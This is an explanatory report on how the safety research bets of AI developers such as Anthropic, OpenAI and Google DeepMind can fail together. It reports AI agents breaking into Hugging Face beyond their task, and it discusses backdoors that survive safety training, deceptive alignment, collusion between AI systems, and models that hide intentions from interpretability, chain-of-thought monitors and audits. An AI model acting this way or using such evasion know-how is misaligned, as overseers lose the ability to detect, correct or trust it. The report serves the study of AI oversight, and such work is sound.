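# Correlated failure among the safety research bets of a single AI developer

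## What it means for a developer's safety bets to fail together

Companies that build large AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, also fund research into keeping those models from causing harm. Nobody knows how to guarantee that result, so each company funds several lines of research at once and hopes that enough of them work. The companies are assuming that any failures will be separate. In a correlated failure, the lines fail together for the same reason, so a company with five of them has little more protection than a company with one.

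A *bet* is a line of safety research that a developer funds without knowing whether it will work. A developer's *portfolio* is the set of bets it holds together and presents as backups for one another. A *condition* is something that must be true of the world, the models or the developer for a bet to succeed. A *shared dependency* is a condition that two or more bets in the same portfolio need. *Joint failure* occurs when all the bets that should back one another up fail. When a single cause brings about joint failure, reliability engineers, who study how machines break down, call it *common-cause failure*.

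Suppose a hospital has two backup generators in its basement, and each has a one in a hundred chance of not starting for reasons of its own (a dead battery in one, bad fuel in the other). If nothing else could stop them, both would fail in one power cut in ten thousand. But if one power cut in a hundred comes with a flood that fills the basement and disables both generators, the hospital loses power in slightly more than one cut in a hundred. Adding a third generator in the basement would barely reduce that risk, while moving one of the two to the roof would reduce it substantially.

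Something close to this happened at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan on 11 March 2011. *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi*, Gil's account for the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes how the reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake hit and the plant coped with the loss of its power lines. Then the tsunami came over the walls and flooded the diesel generator room. The water also reached some of the backup batteries and knocked out the systems operators needed to monitor the reactors. Three reactors melted down. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, lists among the root causes the placing of critical electrical equipment in basements and the slow response to a reassessment in 2002. That reassessment, nine years before the accident, had put the highest expected flood above the level the plant could withstand, so the condition the safeguards shared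 was already on record as false.

### Anthropic's portfolio

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, described its safety research as a portfolio in *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023). This founding statement explains why the company arranged its research the way it did, but it is not an inventory of what the company funds today.

Anthropic wrote that it is very hard to predict how AI systems will behave even in the near future, and harder to predict how safe they will be. So the company declined to take a strong view on how difficult it will be to build advanced AI that poses little risk to people. It treated the difficulty as a spectrum from very easy to impossible and divided it into three scenarios, without giving a probability for any of them.

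In the **optimistic** scenario, the safety methods that existed in 2023 are largely enough. These include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the kinds of answers people rate highly, and Constitutional AI, in which a model does much of the rating against a written set of principles. Catastrophic accidents are then unlikely whatever Anthropic does. Its research would speed up useful applications of AI and reduce near-term harms, and it might move some of its effort to helping policymakers with misuse, automation and shifts of power between countries.

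Anthropic expected safety research to matter most in the **intermediate** scenario, where catastrophe is possible or even plausible and a large scientific effort can prevent it. The company's job here is to identify the risks and to find and spread safe ways of training powerful systems. Steadily improving techniques like Constitutional AI helps a lot in the easier part of this range, but in the harder part, Anthropic's best hope was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse engineer a neural network into algorithms that a person can follow.

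In the **pessimistic** scenario, safety is essentially unsolvable because people cannot control, or dictate values to, a system broadly more capable than they are. No method will work, so the research instead aims to produce convincing evidence of this and warn the world's institutions in time for them to stop the development of dangerous systems. In a near-pessimistic scenario, the effort might instead go into halting AI progress while safety research continues.

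Anthropic's own researchers have not since concluded that the optimistic scenario is correct. Evan Hubinger, who works there on alignment (getting a model to pursue what its makers intend), wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, published in November 2025, that most current language models seemed to him pretty well aligned, but that this was little evidence against the harder scenarios. His colleague Jan Leike told Transformer, in *No, alignment isn’t solved*, that the field was still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman. Both men have good reason to think well of Anthropic's models, so their caution carries more weight. Models keep improving, however, so Leike's reason for caution will eventually stop applying.

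### Hedging across worlds, and redundancy within one

"Portfolio" covers two different promises, and people slide between them.

One purpose of holding several safety bets is to hedge against uncertainty about which world we live in. A homeowner who can't tell whether the next disaster will be a power cut or a fire buys a generator and a sprinkler system. Neither can do the other's job, but the hedge succeeds if one of them is useful in whichever disaster comes. Anthropic's planning for three scenarios is mostly a hedge of this sort.

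The other promise is redundancy, which means having several safeguards against the same harm in the same scenario, so that if one fails, another still works. The hospital bought a second generator for this reason. Anthropic was promising something closer to redundancy when it wrote that it hoped at least some of its portfolio of techniques would help in the intermediate scenario.

Correlated safety bets make a poor hedge because they can leave a developer with no working bet in some scenarios. For example, if a developer has twenty excellent bets but all of them need AI progress to be gradual, none will work if progress jumps. Ideally, the bets in a hedge are negatively correlated rather than merely independent, so that the conditions that make one fail are ones in which another does well.

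Redundancy fails when a single cause gets past safeguards that the developer had counted as separate. The developer can then lose everything to one event, even if it is right about which world it is in. Weak redundancy calls for safeguards that work by different means against the same harm, whereas a gap in a hedge calls for a new bet that covers the missing world.

Anthropic's text shows how a hedge can offer less protection than it seems to. Anthropic wrote that if its work on supervising and training models goes well, it expects to produce models that appear aligned even under very hard tests. Models would appear aligned both in a very optimistic world and in one of the most pessimistic, where they have other aims but have learnt to play along with the tests (deceptive alignment). Telling these two worlds apart seemed "nearly impossible" with other approaches and "merely very difficult"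 with interpretability, which Anthropic called "a big, risky bet" in the same passage.

So the pessimistic part of the hedge depends heavily on interpretability. If interpretability does not produce results in time, the alarm may never sound, and the rest of the portfolio will meanwhile appear to be succeeding. Anthropic also planned a partial second route to the alarm, which was to deliberately train dangerous traits such as deception into small models and learn the warning signs before large models have them. This route works only if what people learn from small models carries over to large ones.

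A developer can also keep a method in reserve. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that an unused method can be worth having because conditions change. In their example, if AI systems turned out to develop resistance to shutdown under current training, a developer with another training method available could switch to it. A reserve method helps only if the developer notices the change and has the time and the will to act on it, and every method in reserve depends on these same conditions.

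### A method that never arrives, and a safeguard that leaks

A bet can fail by never producing a method that works. Anthropic said in 2023 that it could not guarantee its line of research would succeed, and that this was true of every research programme. A developer can often see this kind of failure coming. If the method isn't ready as the deadline approaches, the developer can still slow down or move the money to other work.

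A deployed safeguard fails by letting harm through, and the developer may learn of the weakness only from the damage. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, finds that developers have made their models harder to attack but that attackers still succeed at a high rate. One crowd-sourced project collected over 60,000 attacks that made leading models break their companies' policies. For prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read, the success rates that developers reported fell across models released between May 2024 and August 2025 but were still fairly high at the end of that period.

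A one in ten chance of failure means something different for a deployed filter than for a research programme. The filter faces thousands of attempts a day, so its owner can count how many get past. The research programme runs only once, so its one in ten chance is a judgement about a single outcome, which counting can't check.

In the worst case, several bets fail together and the developer doesn't notice. A research bet appears to succeed, so the developer deploys the method and counts it as a success, but the method has a flaw that no test has exposed. If several bets owe their apparent success to the same tests, the developer is wrong about several methods at once.

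### Defence in depth and the ten safeguards

The usual way to compensate for imperfect safeguards is to combine several of them, which engineers call defence in depth. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes versions of it in nuclear reactors, aviation, chemical plants and biosecurity. Bengio and colleagues give the example of infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing are each imperfect but together substantially reduce the risk of infection. Dung and Mai note that OpenAI lists defence in depth as a core principle and that Google DeepMind appeals to it in its approach to misuse.

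The standard picture comes from James Reason, who compared a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese in a row. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens only when holes in all the slices line up. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes these holes as opening and closing at random. That is a strong assumption, because Reason also attributed holes to latent failures, which *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations* explains as weaknesses such as poor management decisions and flawed design. One bad decision high up in an organisation can put a hole in the same place in every slice, so that the holes line up without any coincidence.

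Dung and Mai put numbers on the difference. Begin with one safeguard that fails one time in a hundred. Replace it with ten worse ones that each fail one time in ten, where any one of the ten is enough to prevent the harm. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is

0.1 × 0.1 × … × 0.1 (ten times) = 0.1¹⁰ = 0.0000000001,

or one in ten billion. Now suppose the failures are perfectly correlated. (Correlation is a number from −1 to 1 for how far two outcomes move together. At 0 there is no linear link, and at 1, for safeguards like these, each fails exactly when the others do.) The chance that all ten fail is then 0.1. Nine of the safeguards have added nothing, and the developer is ten times worse off than with the single good one it started from.

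The ten safeguards and their one-in-ten failure rate are hypothetical, but the size of the gap between independent and shared failure carries over to real cases. All ten safeguards are a billion times more likely to fail if they always fail together than if they fail independently, even though each one is equally good in both cases. A developer that reports only how good each safeguard is therefore leaves out most of what determines the result. Dung and Mai conclude that research money should often go to a method that fails more often but for unusual reasons, rather than to a more reliable one that fails along with everything else.

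The multiplication is also valid only if each safeguard would be sufficient by itself. If one method works only after another has worked, both must succeed, and each additional step of this kind makes the plan more likely to fail.

Real safeguards fall somewhere between the extremes. In the aircraft accident described in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks*, the safeguards came close to all failing together. A bomb with four safety mechanisms fell from an aircraft that was breaking up. The fall disengaged one mechanism and the break-up made two others useless, which left one. Dung and Mai cite an experiment that Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024 on an AI model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave when a certain phrase appears in its instructions. Human feedback, further training on good answers and training against deliberate attacks could all fail to remove the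 backdoor, even in combination. A likely reason is that all three work on behaviour the trainers can see, and the model behaves well without the trigger.

Bengio and colleagues define defence in depth as layers that are "independent and overlapping", so a stack of safeguards that aren't independent doesn't qualify. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safety methods for AI systems that predict how their surroundings will respond, specifies that layers should rest on partly independent observations, models and authority. Two monitors that read the same log share an observation. They share a model if the developer built both from the same underlying one, and an authority if one manager can switch both off.

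To check a developer's claim to have a portfolio of safety bets, a reviewer can first list the bets and the conditions each one needs. The reviewer can then score the overlap in a table of methods against weaknesses, as Dung and Mai do, to see which conditions many bets share. The next step is to test those conditions against the evidence, especially that AI progress stays gradual, that weaker models are trustworthy enough to help supervise stronger ones, and that people can judge what a model produces. From the results, the reviewer can calculate the chance of joint failure, allowing for the possibility that bets that look separate in calm times will fail together in a crisis, as investments sometimes do. The reviewer can then judge whether the bets are as independent as the developer's claim requires.

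## Listing a developer's bets and the conditions each one needs

The list should come from the developer's own documents as far as possible, because a company can hardly dispute a condition that it wrote down itself. For each bet, the reviewer records four things:

1. what success would be;
2. what must be true for the bet to succeed;
3. the sentence in which the developer states or implies that condition;
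4. what would show the condition to be false.

When there is no sentence to copy, the condition may still be real, but the reviewer needs to label it as their own inference. The fourth entry excludes conditions too vague to check.

It also helps to ask what would follow if a condition were false. Suppose a developer plans for powerful AI by 2030 and it arrives in 2045. The delay doesn't make any of the research fail, and it gives the developer fifteen more years to work. An assumption like this explains why a developer chose its bets, but no bet depends on it, so it doesn't belong on the list.

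### Anthropic's research directions of 2023

In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic named six directions: mechanistic interpretability, scalable oversight, process-oriented learning, understanding generalisation, testing for dangerous failure modes, and societal impacts and evaluations.

Scalable oversight makes a good first entry because Anthropic explained its reasoning at length. Scalable oversight methods use AI help so that people can supervise models more capable than themselves. To succeed, they would have to produce enough accurate feedback to train such a model safely. Anthropic believed the only way to get that feedback was "to have AI systems partially supervise themselves or assist humans in their own supervision", so the helper models must be trustworthy. It also wanted to magnify a small amount of good human supervision into a large amount of AI supervision, which works only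 if the human supervision is right. Anthropic worried that a model could fool people into rewarding misleading advice. An experiment would count against the bet if people with AI help approved wrong answers as often as people without it. The list also includes gradual progress as an inferred condition. Anthropic did not state it, but a helper far weaker than the model it checks is in much the same position as an unaided person.

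Process-oriented learning rewards a model for how it works instead of for the result. Anthropic hoped that people would keep understanding each step, because the model would have to justify its steps to them, and that the model would get no reward for reaching a goal by a trick. This requires that people, or the models standing in for them, can judge the steps, and that the model shows the steps it actually took. The second condition fails if a model gives acceptable reasons for a choice it made on other grounds. Anthropic expected the method to work up to human-level capabilities and somewhat beyond, so the bet does not cover models far more capable than people.

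Researchers studying generalisation try to trace a model's outputs back to its training data. If a model plays the part of a deceptive AI, they want to know whether it is repeating a near-identical passage or has absorbed the trait. They can only do this once someone has noticed that the output is worrying.

Anthropic wanted its tests on small models with deliberately trained bad traits to produce "detailed quantitative models of how these tendencies vary with scale". That requires the tendencies to change predictably with size. But the same statement justifies Anthropic's work on large models by arguing that they differ in kind from small ones, with "sudden, unpredictable changes". Both can be true if some traits grow smoothly and others jump. In that case, the small-model work is least reliable for the traits that most need an early warning. A reviewer should copy both sentences into the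 list.

Societal impacts research measures what models can do and how people might use them, partly to inform policy. It is useful, but it would not stop a model with aims of its own if the other bets failed.

### The bumpers of 2025

*Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, comes much closer to promising redundancy. Its author wanted "many largely-independent lines of defense" against a misaligned model. The author also wrote that the approach had already motivated major parts of Anthropic's safety portfolio, but that the opinions in the essay were personal. A reviewer can reasonably treat the remark about the portfolio as evidence of what Anthropic funds, and the essay's hypotheses as one researcher's view.

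The title refers to the barriers that keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutters. The developer trains a model and audits it at several points with many methods at once, such as reading its internal states or questioning it outside its usual role as an assistant. If the developer finds a warning sign, it looks for the cause, rewinds the training and tries again. Once the warning signs stop, it releases the model and keeps monitoring it. The plan is for "early AGI" (artificial general intelligence), by which the author meant systems about as capable as human experts in at least some important fields.

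The case for bumpers has four hypotheses:

- **Detection is tractable.** If an early AGI system is misaligned enough to do unrecoverable harm, some known technique could probably reveal it in time. If this is false, the loop can end with a dangerous model that passes every audit.
- **Alignment is tractable.** Existing methods, such as training on human ratings or against written principles, can produce an adequately aligned system at least under ideal circumstances. If this is false, the warning signs keep coming and the developer never gets a model it can release.
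- **Alignment is not clearly trivial.** Ordinary training could plausibly go wrong. If this is false, the bumpers were a waste of money.
- **Alignment theory is not tractable soon.** Nobody will shortly be able to predict whether a given attempt at alignment will succeed. If this is false, the developer has something better than trial and error.

Only detection and the tractability of alignment are conditions in the sense used here. A failure of detection is much worse than a failure of tractability because there is no sign that it has happened.

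For detection, the author cited a trial in which several independent methods revealed facts about a model's alignment that ordinary testing did not, though under favourable circumstances. The author also observed that there had been essentially no natural cases of misalignment that thorough testing before release clearly could not have caught. This second piece of evidence is weaker than it looks, because misalignment that escaped the tests and hasn't yet done visible harm would not be among the known cases.

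The most useful part of the essay for a reviewer is its description of what a model would need to do to get past all the bumpers. The model would have to keep its intentions out of both its readable internal states and its written reasoning. It would also have to tell real opportunities from staged ones without much more unwritten reasoning than 2025 models could manage. And it would have to do all this without being substantially superhuman, while people spot-checked its work. The bumpers therefore share three conditions: people can read some of what the model is thinking, the tests look like real use, and people can still judge the work.

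In a footnote, the author filled in the fourth entry of the list with three findings that would cast doubt on the bumpers. The first is that a model's internals show it carefully planning to evade several behavioural tests. The second is that a model misbehaves in a honeypot (a staged temptation) while its internals look harmless. The third is that a model responds to facts about its situation, such as the date, that testers can't fake.

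The bumpers also become less reliable with use, because each time the developer retrains a model until the alarm stops, it selects slightly for models that don't set off the alarm. The author thought a developer with excellent versions of all the bumpers might plausibly run this loop thousands of times. With two or three bumpers and bad luck, a handful of rounds could produce a model that evades them. Both the number and the diversity of the bumpers matter, and the author acknowledged that correlated failures across them were possible.

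The author expected higher capability to start undermining both main conditions at the same point, when models become substantially superhuman at reasoning. Existing training methods would then work less well, and models might evade the audits meant to check that training, using methods no human tester had thought of. The author answered that early AGI systems should by then be able to automate much of safety research. But those systems would have gone through the same loop of training and audits, and if it had let a misaligned one through, this solution would have failed too.

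### What the documents of 2026 add

Anthropic publishes dated goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. On 19 October 2026 it retired the roadmap's alignment goal "in its current form" while it considers which goals work best. That goal concerned keeping Claude in line with its constitution, the written principles on which Anthropic trains it. Anthropic reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments, but that it had tested its safety arguments against deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it intended. It kept a minimum commitment to keep the public constitution up to date. A reviewer therefore cannot learn Anthropic's alignment bets in late 2026 from the roadmap's goals.

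The roadmap contains one large addition, which Anthropic calls "eyes on everything". By 1 January 2027, the company wants to have central records of all its critical AI development, and AI that searches them for worrying behaviour by staff or models. Anthropic also thinks it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, so the monitoring may be ready with very little time to spare. The main security goal, due in July 2027, could come too late. Anthropic gave a reason to doubt the time condition when it wrote, in explaining a planned policy framework on the pace of AI, that automated research "could accelerate progress faster than governance or safety measures can keep up".

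Anthropic's risk reports are a better source for the alignment bets. The *Sabotage Risk Report* on the model Claude Opus 4.6 includes an alignment assessment and, separately, a claim that the model could not undermine that assessment. Anthropic thereby stated a condition that its own test depends on. It based the claim partly on the model's limited reliability on complex tasks, a weakness that will shrink as models improve. By April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview had sections on opaque reasoning and on how well the model keeps secrets.

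In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the company's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated, so models now score too well for the tests to measure progress. A roadmap passage dated February 2026 still puts the risk of catastrophic sabotage at "very low", so a reviewer has to check the date of each statement as well as its wording.

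### The Anthropic table

In the table below, "stated" means Anthropic wrote the condition down or plainly implied it. "Inferred" means the condition follows from how the bet works. A dash means the bet has no obvious need for the condition. The column on tests also covers training situations, since what a model learns in them has to carry over to real use.

| Bet | Gradual progress | Trustworthy helper models | Ability to judge outputs | Readable internals or reasoning | Tests that resemble deployment | Time and money |
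|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability | – | – | – | stated | – | inferred |
| Scalable oversight | inferred | stated | stated | – | inferred | inferred |
| Process-oriented learning | – | inferred | stated | stated | inferred | inferred |
| Understanding generalisation | – | – | inferred | inferred | – | inferred |
| Dangerous traits in small models | stated | – | – | – | inferred | inferred |
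| Societal impacts | – | – | – | – | inferred | inferred |
| Audits before release | inferred | inferred | stated | stated | stated | stated |
| Retraining after a warning sign | – | – | inferred | inferred | stated | stated |
| Monitoring after release | inferred | inferred | inferred | stated | – | stated |
| "Eyes on everything" | – | stated | inferred | – | – | stated |

Anthropic stated 16 of these 38 dependencies. The other 22 are inferences, and another reviewer would probably reach different conclusions on a few. For example, the audits are marked "inferred" under helper models because Anthropic now automates much of its alignment assessment, so models presumably do some of the judging.

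Seven of the ten bets depend on someone being able to judge a model's output. Interpretability depends on fewer of the listed conditions than any other bet except societal impacts. This fits the special role Anthropic gave interpretability. But the audits and the search for causes also use interpretability, so if it fails, they lose one of their tools.

Every bet needs time and money, so a reviewer can't use that column to tell the bets apart. The column still matters because the developer doesn't fully control how much of either it will have. "Putting up Bumpers" warns that each retraining might mean throwing away much of an expensive run, and that the plan would then need competitors and regulators to allow as much time as it takes.

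The documents don't show how Anthropic divides its staff and money among the bets, so a reviewer can't tell a major effort from a token one. They also don't establish how far a helper model can fall behind the model it checks, or whether the two are likely to share the same faults.

They also assume that a safeguard is switched on. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August that filters against helping with biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access. A list drawn from the developer's research statements would not have included the condition that safeguards are running.

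### OpenAI's principles and two ways to align a model

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives five principles: learning from the release of real systems, defence in depth, methods that scale, human control and community effort. The conditions are easier to find here than the bets. OpenAI made the need for gradual progress plain when it wrote that it once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap, but now sees a series of increasingly useful systems and learns from each how to make the next one safe. It used "methods that scale" to mean those that work better as models become more capable. It believed that people could harness greater intelligence to align superintelligence, but added that this was "not yet proven".

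In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), divided the alignment training now in practical use into two classes. In the first, the developer rewards good behaviour while training a model to achieve goals, usually by having another AI grade the model's actions against a written set of principles. This works well on average but depends on how many kinds of situation the training covered. Pachocki's example was the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions outside their task and against the spirit of their training.

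The other class relies on what a model has learnt from its initial training on huge amounts of text. The developer adds texts that encourage good behaviour, or steers the model towards a well-behaved character it has picked up from its training texts. This approach can fail if the developer later trains the model hard enough on very difficult goals, because the model can learn to distort its good-sounding thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal.

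The two classes fail for different reasons, gaps in coverage and too much pressure, so each gives some protection against the other's failure. But both depend on the model carrying its values into unfamiliar situations, and OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of when that happens. Pachocki therefore thought the ability to check alignment was arguably more important than the training methods. OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking is chain-of-thought monitoring, or reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. He reported that OpenAI was becoming less able to rely on it. Models mix their reasoning with messages that the company has to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. The last change also weakens one of the obstacles that the bumpers essay relied on a year earlier, at least if Anthropic's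 models are developing the same way.

OpenAI tries not to reward or punish the written reasoning, because that pressure gives a model an incentive to hide things. This rule is hard to combine with process-oriented learning, which rewards steps that people approve of. A developer that fully pursued both would damage one bet to improve the other. Anthropic currently faces this conflict. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) lists among the matters in the August report that the company exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". A list of bets should therefore record where bets conflict as well as where they share a need.

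### Google DeepMind's bets and assumptions

*AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) named three "big bets". The first was amplified oversight, Google DeepMind's name for scalable oversight. The second was frontier safety, which tests whether a model is capable of catastrophic harm. The third was mechanistic interpretability, which might help with both. These bets are parts of one effort more than backups for one another, and the team admitted that they "do not necessarily add up to a systematic way of addressing risk". Even perfect oversight might not be enough, because a model can behave differently in situations unlike its training.

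The more systematic version followed about six months later, in April 2025. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, gave five core assumptions:

- **Current paradigm continuation:** leading AI systems will keep coming from learning and search with ever more computing power and data.
- **No human ceiling:** capabilities will not stop at the level of the most capable people.
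- **Uncertain timelines:** nobody knows when highly capable AI will arrive, but 2030 is plausible.
- **Potential for accelerating improvement:** AI that automates research could speed up its own development.
- **Approximate continuity:** capabilities will not jump far if computing power and research effort rise gradually.

Three of Google DeepMind's five assumptions are precautions, because its job would get easier if AI stalled at the human level, arrived late, or failed to accelerate. The assumption that the current paradigm will continue can fail in two ways, and Shah and colleagues considered both. If progress stalls, much of the research is no longer needed, but much of the danger also disappears. If a new kind of AI replaces the present one, many of the plans no longer fit and the company must "fundamentally reconsider" its approach. So of the five assumptions, only a failure of continuity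 or a paradigm shift could make many of the bets fail together.

By July 2026 the list had changed again. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) reported that the interpretability team had moved most of its effort away from sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a model's internal activity into parts that people can label, after mostly negative results. A portfolio should work this way, with effort moving away from bets that disappoint. A newer line, "deep alignment", improves current Gemini models in the hope that the lessons will carry over. It explicitly depends on current models being similar enough to the future ones that will substantially speed up AI research.

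The team also invests heavily in chain-of-thought monitoring. If that stops working, it expects to rely next on AI control, meaning safeguards that prevent harm even from a misaligned model. But Shah and Farquhar also listed better control monitors as a benefit of keeping a model's reasoning readable for longer. If readable reasoning disappears early, AI control will be a weaker fallback when the company needs it.

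### Plan or portfolio?

A step-by-step plan fails if any step fails, whereas a portfolio of bets may need only one to succeed. Dickens (2026) argues in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* that companies mostly publish plans of the first kind, which he calls depth-first. If step one needs condition A and step two needs condition B, the plan fails when either condition is false. A breadth-first plan would add an action that still works if A is false, and another that works if both A and B are false.

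His example is the 2025 Google DeepMind approach, which he considers the best of the leading companies' plans. (He wrote most of the post soon after it came out and was unsure in 2026 how the plans had changed.) He finds eight conditions in it:

1. Progress is fairly predictable, with no unexpectedly large jumps.
2. When stronger capabilities appear, there is time to work out safeguards.
3. Someone can tell what level of capability is dangerous.
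4. Tests can bring out dangerous capabilities if they exist.
5. The AI that helps with alignment research is itself aligned, or its misalignment is easy to spot, or it doesn't need to be aligned.
6. Google spends enough computing power on alignment research instead of something more profitable.
7. An AI useful enough to solve alignment is not itself an existential threat.
8. An AI short of superintelligence can solve alignment.

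Dickens argues that even if each condition is probably true, all eight are much less likely to be true together. If each were 90 per cent likely and independent of the others, the chance of all eight being true would be 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent.

Condition 1 is partly stricter than necessary. Shah and colleagues assume that a given increase in inputs won't produce a large jump in capability, but they explicitly don't assume any limit on how fast progress happens in calendar time. In the exchange quoted in *On Google's Safety Plan*, Google's side replied that the approach should handle bigger jumps than those between GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

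Google has alternatives to condition 2. It could have safeguards ready in advance, which is why Shah and colleagues chose methods that it can add quickly to existing systems. It could also use AI to speed up the safety research, but that would require the last four conditions to hold. Conditions 3 and 4 are necessary only while Google waits for a worrying test result before it adds safeguards against misuse. It could instead protect every new leading model whatever the test results, though this would have drawbacks.

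Conditions 5 to 8 concern bootstrapping, in which aligned AI systems help to align their successors. Shah and colleagues expected bootstrapping to be a key part of safety if anyone builds superintelligence, though it was not the main aim of their approach. These four conditions may therefore not apply to a moderately superhuman model, but they mostly apply to the route to superintelligence that Dickens has in mind. If condition 5 holds because the helper is aligned, condition 7 adds little. Condition 8 is stronger than it has to be, since no single AI must solve the whole problem if each generation can align the next, but then every generation has to succeed.

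Removing conditions 2 and 7 leaves six, and 0.9⁶ is still only about 53 per cent, so Dickens's criticism holds even though he overcounted somewhat.

He may even be too generous on condition 5. He welcomes its three alternatives, and he also credits Google with some breadth for having two lines of defence: training an aligned model, and containing the damage if that fails. Shah and colleagues wrote that only the first line makes bootstrapping possible, because a contained but misaligned model might sabotage alignment research in ways that are hard to verify, and even if it did no harm, it might not try its best. Containment is therefore a backup if a misaligned model tries to do damage, but not if Google needs that model to align the next one.

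## Scoring which safety methods share which weaknesses

After listing a developer's bets and conditions, a reviewer should score how far the bets would fail in the same circumstances. Dung and Mai tried this for the whole field of AI safety. They judged seven methods for aligning AI against seven failure modes, in a preprint of October 2025 and then in conference proceedings of July 2026. They define a failure mode as a condition in which a method has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. This is usually the opposite of a condition the method needs to succeed. For example, scalable oversight needs trustworthy helper models, so untrustworthy helpers are one of its failure modes.

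Some failure modes threaten only one family of methods. For example, if people are easier to persuade of falsehoods than of truths, debate between AI systems would fail, but few other methods would. Dung and Mai scored only general failure modes, which can affect methods that have little in common technically and could therefore make a whole portfolio fail.

### The methods and the failure modes

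Three of the methods take little extra work because they fit the usual way of training a model, which is to start with a huge amount of text and then adjust the model's behaviour. They are reinforcement learning from human feedback, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (the method behind Constitutional AI), and weak-to-strong generalisation. The last trains a strong model on a weaker supervisor's judgements, in the hope that it will do better than the supervisor and not just copy its mistakes. Burns and colleagues found such gains in 2023, though not on every task.

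Two more methods are meant to extend what a human supervisor can do. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, a person picks the winner, and the developer rewards the winning system. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker AI systems can handle. The developer trains a stronger AI on what the person and the weaker systems achieved together, then repeats the process with the stronger AI in their place.

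Representation engineering belongs to interpretability. It finds patterns in a model's internal activity that are associated with concepts such as honesty, and strengthens or suppresses them. Scientist AI, a different kind of system that Yoshua Bengio and others proposed in 2025, would explain what it observes and answer questions, with a stated degree of uncertainty, but would not act or pursue goals.

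The seven failure modes are:

- *Safety tax:* developers are unwilling or unable to bear the cost of the method, which is often a less capable model.
- *Capability growth:* AI becomes extremely capable, or its capabilities rise very fast or in jumps.
- *Early deception:* models develop a strong tendency towards deceptive alignment early in their training.
- *Collusion:* AI systems that should train or check one another cooperate to defeat the safeguard.
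- *Emergent misalignment:* training on one narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues produced this in 2025 by training models to write insecure computer code.
- *Hard evaluation:* judging a piece of work is not much easier than producing it.
- *Dangerous generalisation:* a model behaves well in the situations its training covered and harmfully in new ones.

In the table below, "weak" means Dung and Mai think the method has the failure mode, and a dash means they think it doesn't. An asterisk marks a cell that their own text contradicts somewhere.

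| Method | Safety tax | Capability growth | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Dangerous generalisation | Total weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | – | weak | weak | – | weak | weak | weak | 5 |
| AI feedback | – | weak | weak | weak | weak | weak | weak | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong | – | weak | weak | weak | weak | weak | weak | 6 |
| Debate | unclear | weak | – | weak | weak | weak | weak | 5 |
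| Representation engineering | – | – | weak | – | – | – | weak* | 2 |
| Scientist AI | weak | unclear* | – | unclear | – | – | – | 1 |
| Iterated amplification | weak | – | –* | –* | – | – | weak | 2 |
| **Methods affected** | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 27 |

### Where the methods overlap

Dangerous generalisation affects every method except Scientist AI, which doesn't rely on alignment training. Researchers have a poor understanding of why models generalise from training to new situations the way they do, and Dung and Mai rank this among the most pressing problems in AI safety.

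Capability growth, emergent misalignment and hard evaluation each affect the same four methods: human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong generalisation and debate. If a developer relied only on those four, all of its methods would be exposed to all three weaknesses. But the table partly counts one weakness twice. Human feedback fails at very high capability because people can no longer tell whether an answer is right, and it fails under hard evaluation for much the same reason.

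The three cheap methods share nearly all their weaknesses. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical rows, and human feedback differs from them only on collusion, because people provide its ratings and there is no second AI to collude with. A developer that already uses human feedback and adds the other two may get a model that behaves better in ordinary use, but the additions cover no new failure modes.

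Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, dangerous generalisation. Representation engineering doesn't need anyone to judge the model's answers, and it could probably help against emergent misalignment, which one study traced to internal patterns linked to "evil" personas. A model that learnt early to deceive might fool it, but debate should expose deception because each side gains by revealing the other's lies. Dung and Mai therefore want much more research on fitting debate into standard training, with representation engineering as an additional layer. They think the leading companies are well placed to do this research, but say nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice.

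Dung and Mai expect those companies to neglect Scientist AI and iterated amplification, because a company that accepts a weaker model risks falling behind its competitors. Publicly funded projects don't face the same pressure. Dung and Mai find Scientist AI the more tractable of the two, since it doesn't need human annotations and has no obvious ceiling on performance. They also call for political action to make developers more willing to accept safety taxes, and think political control over how AI capabilities develop could be very valuable.

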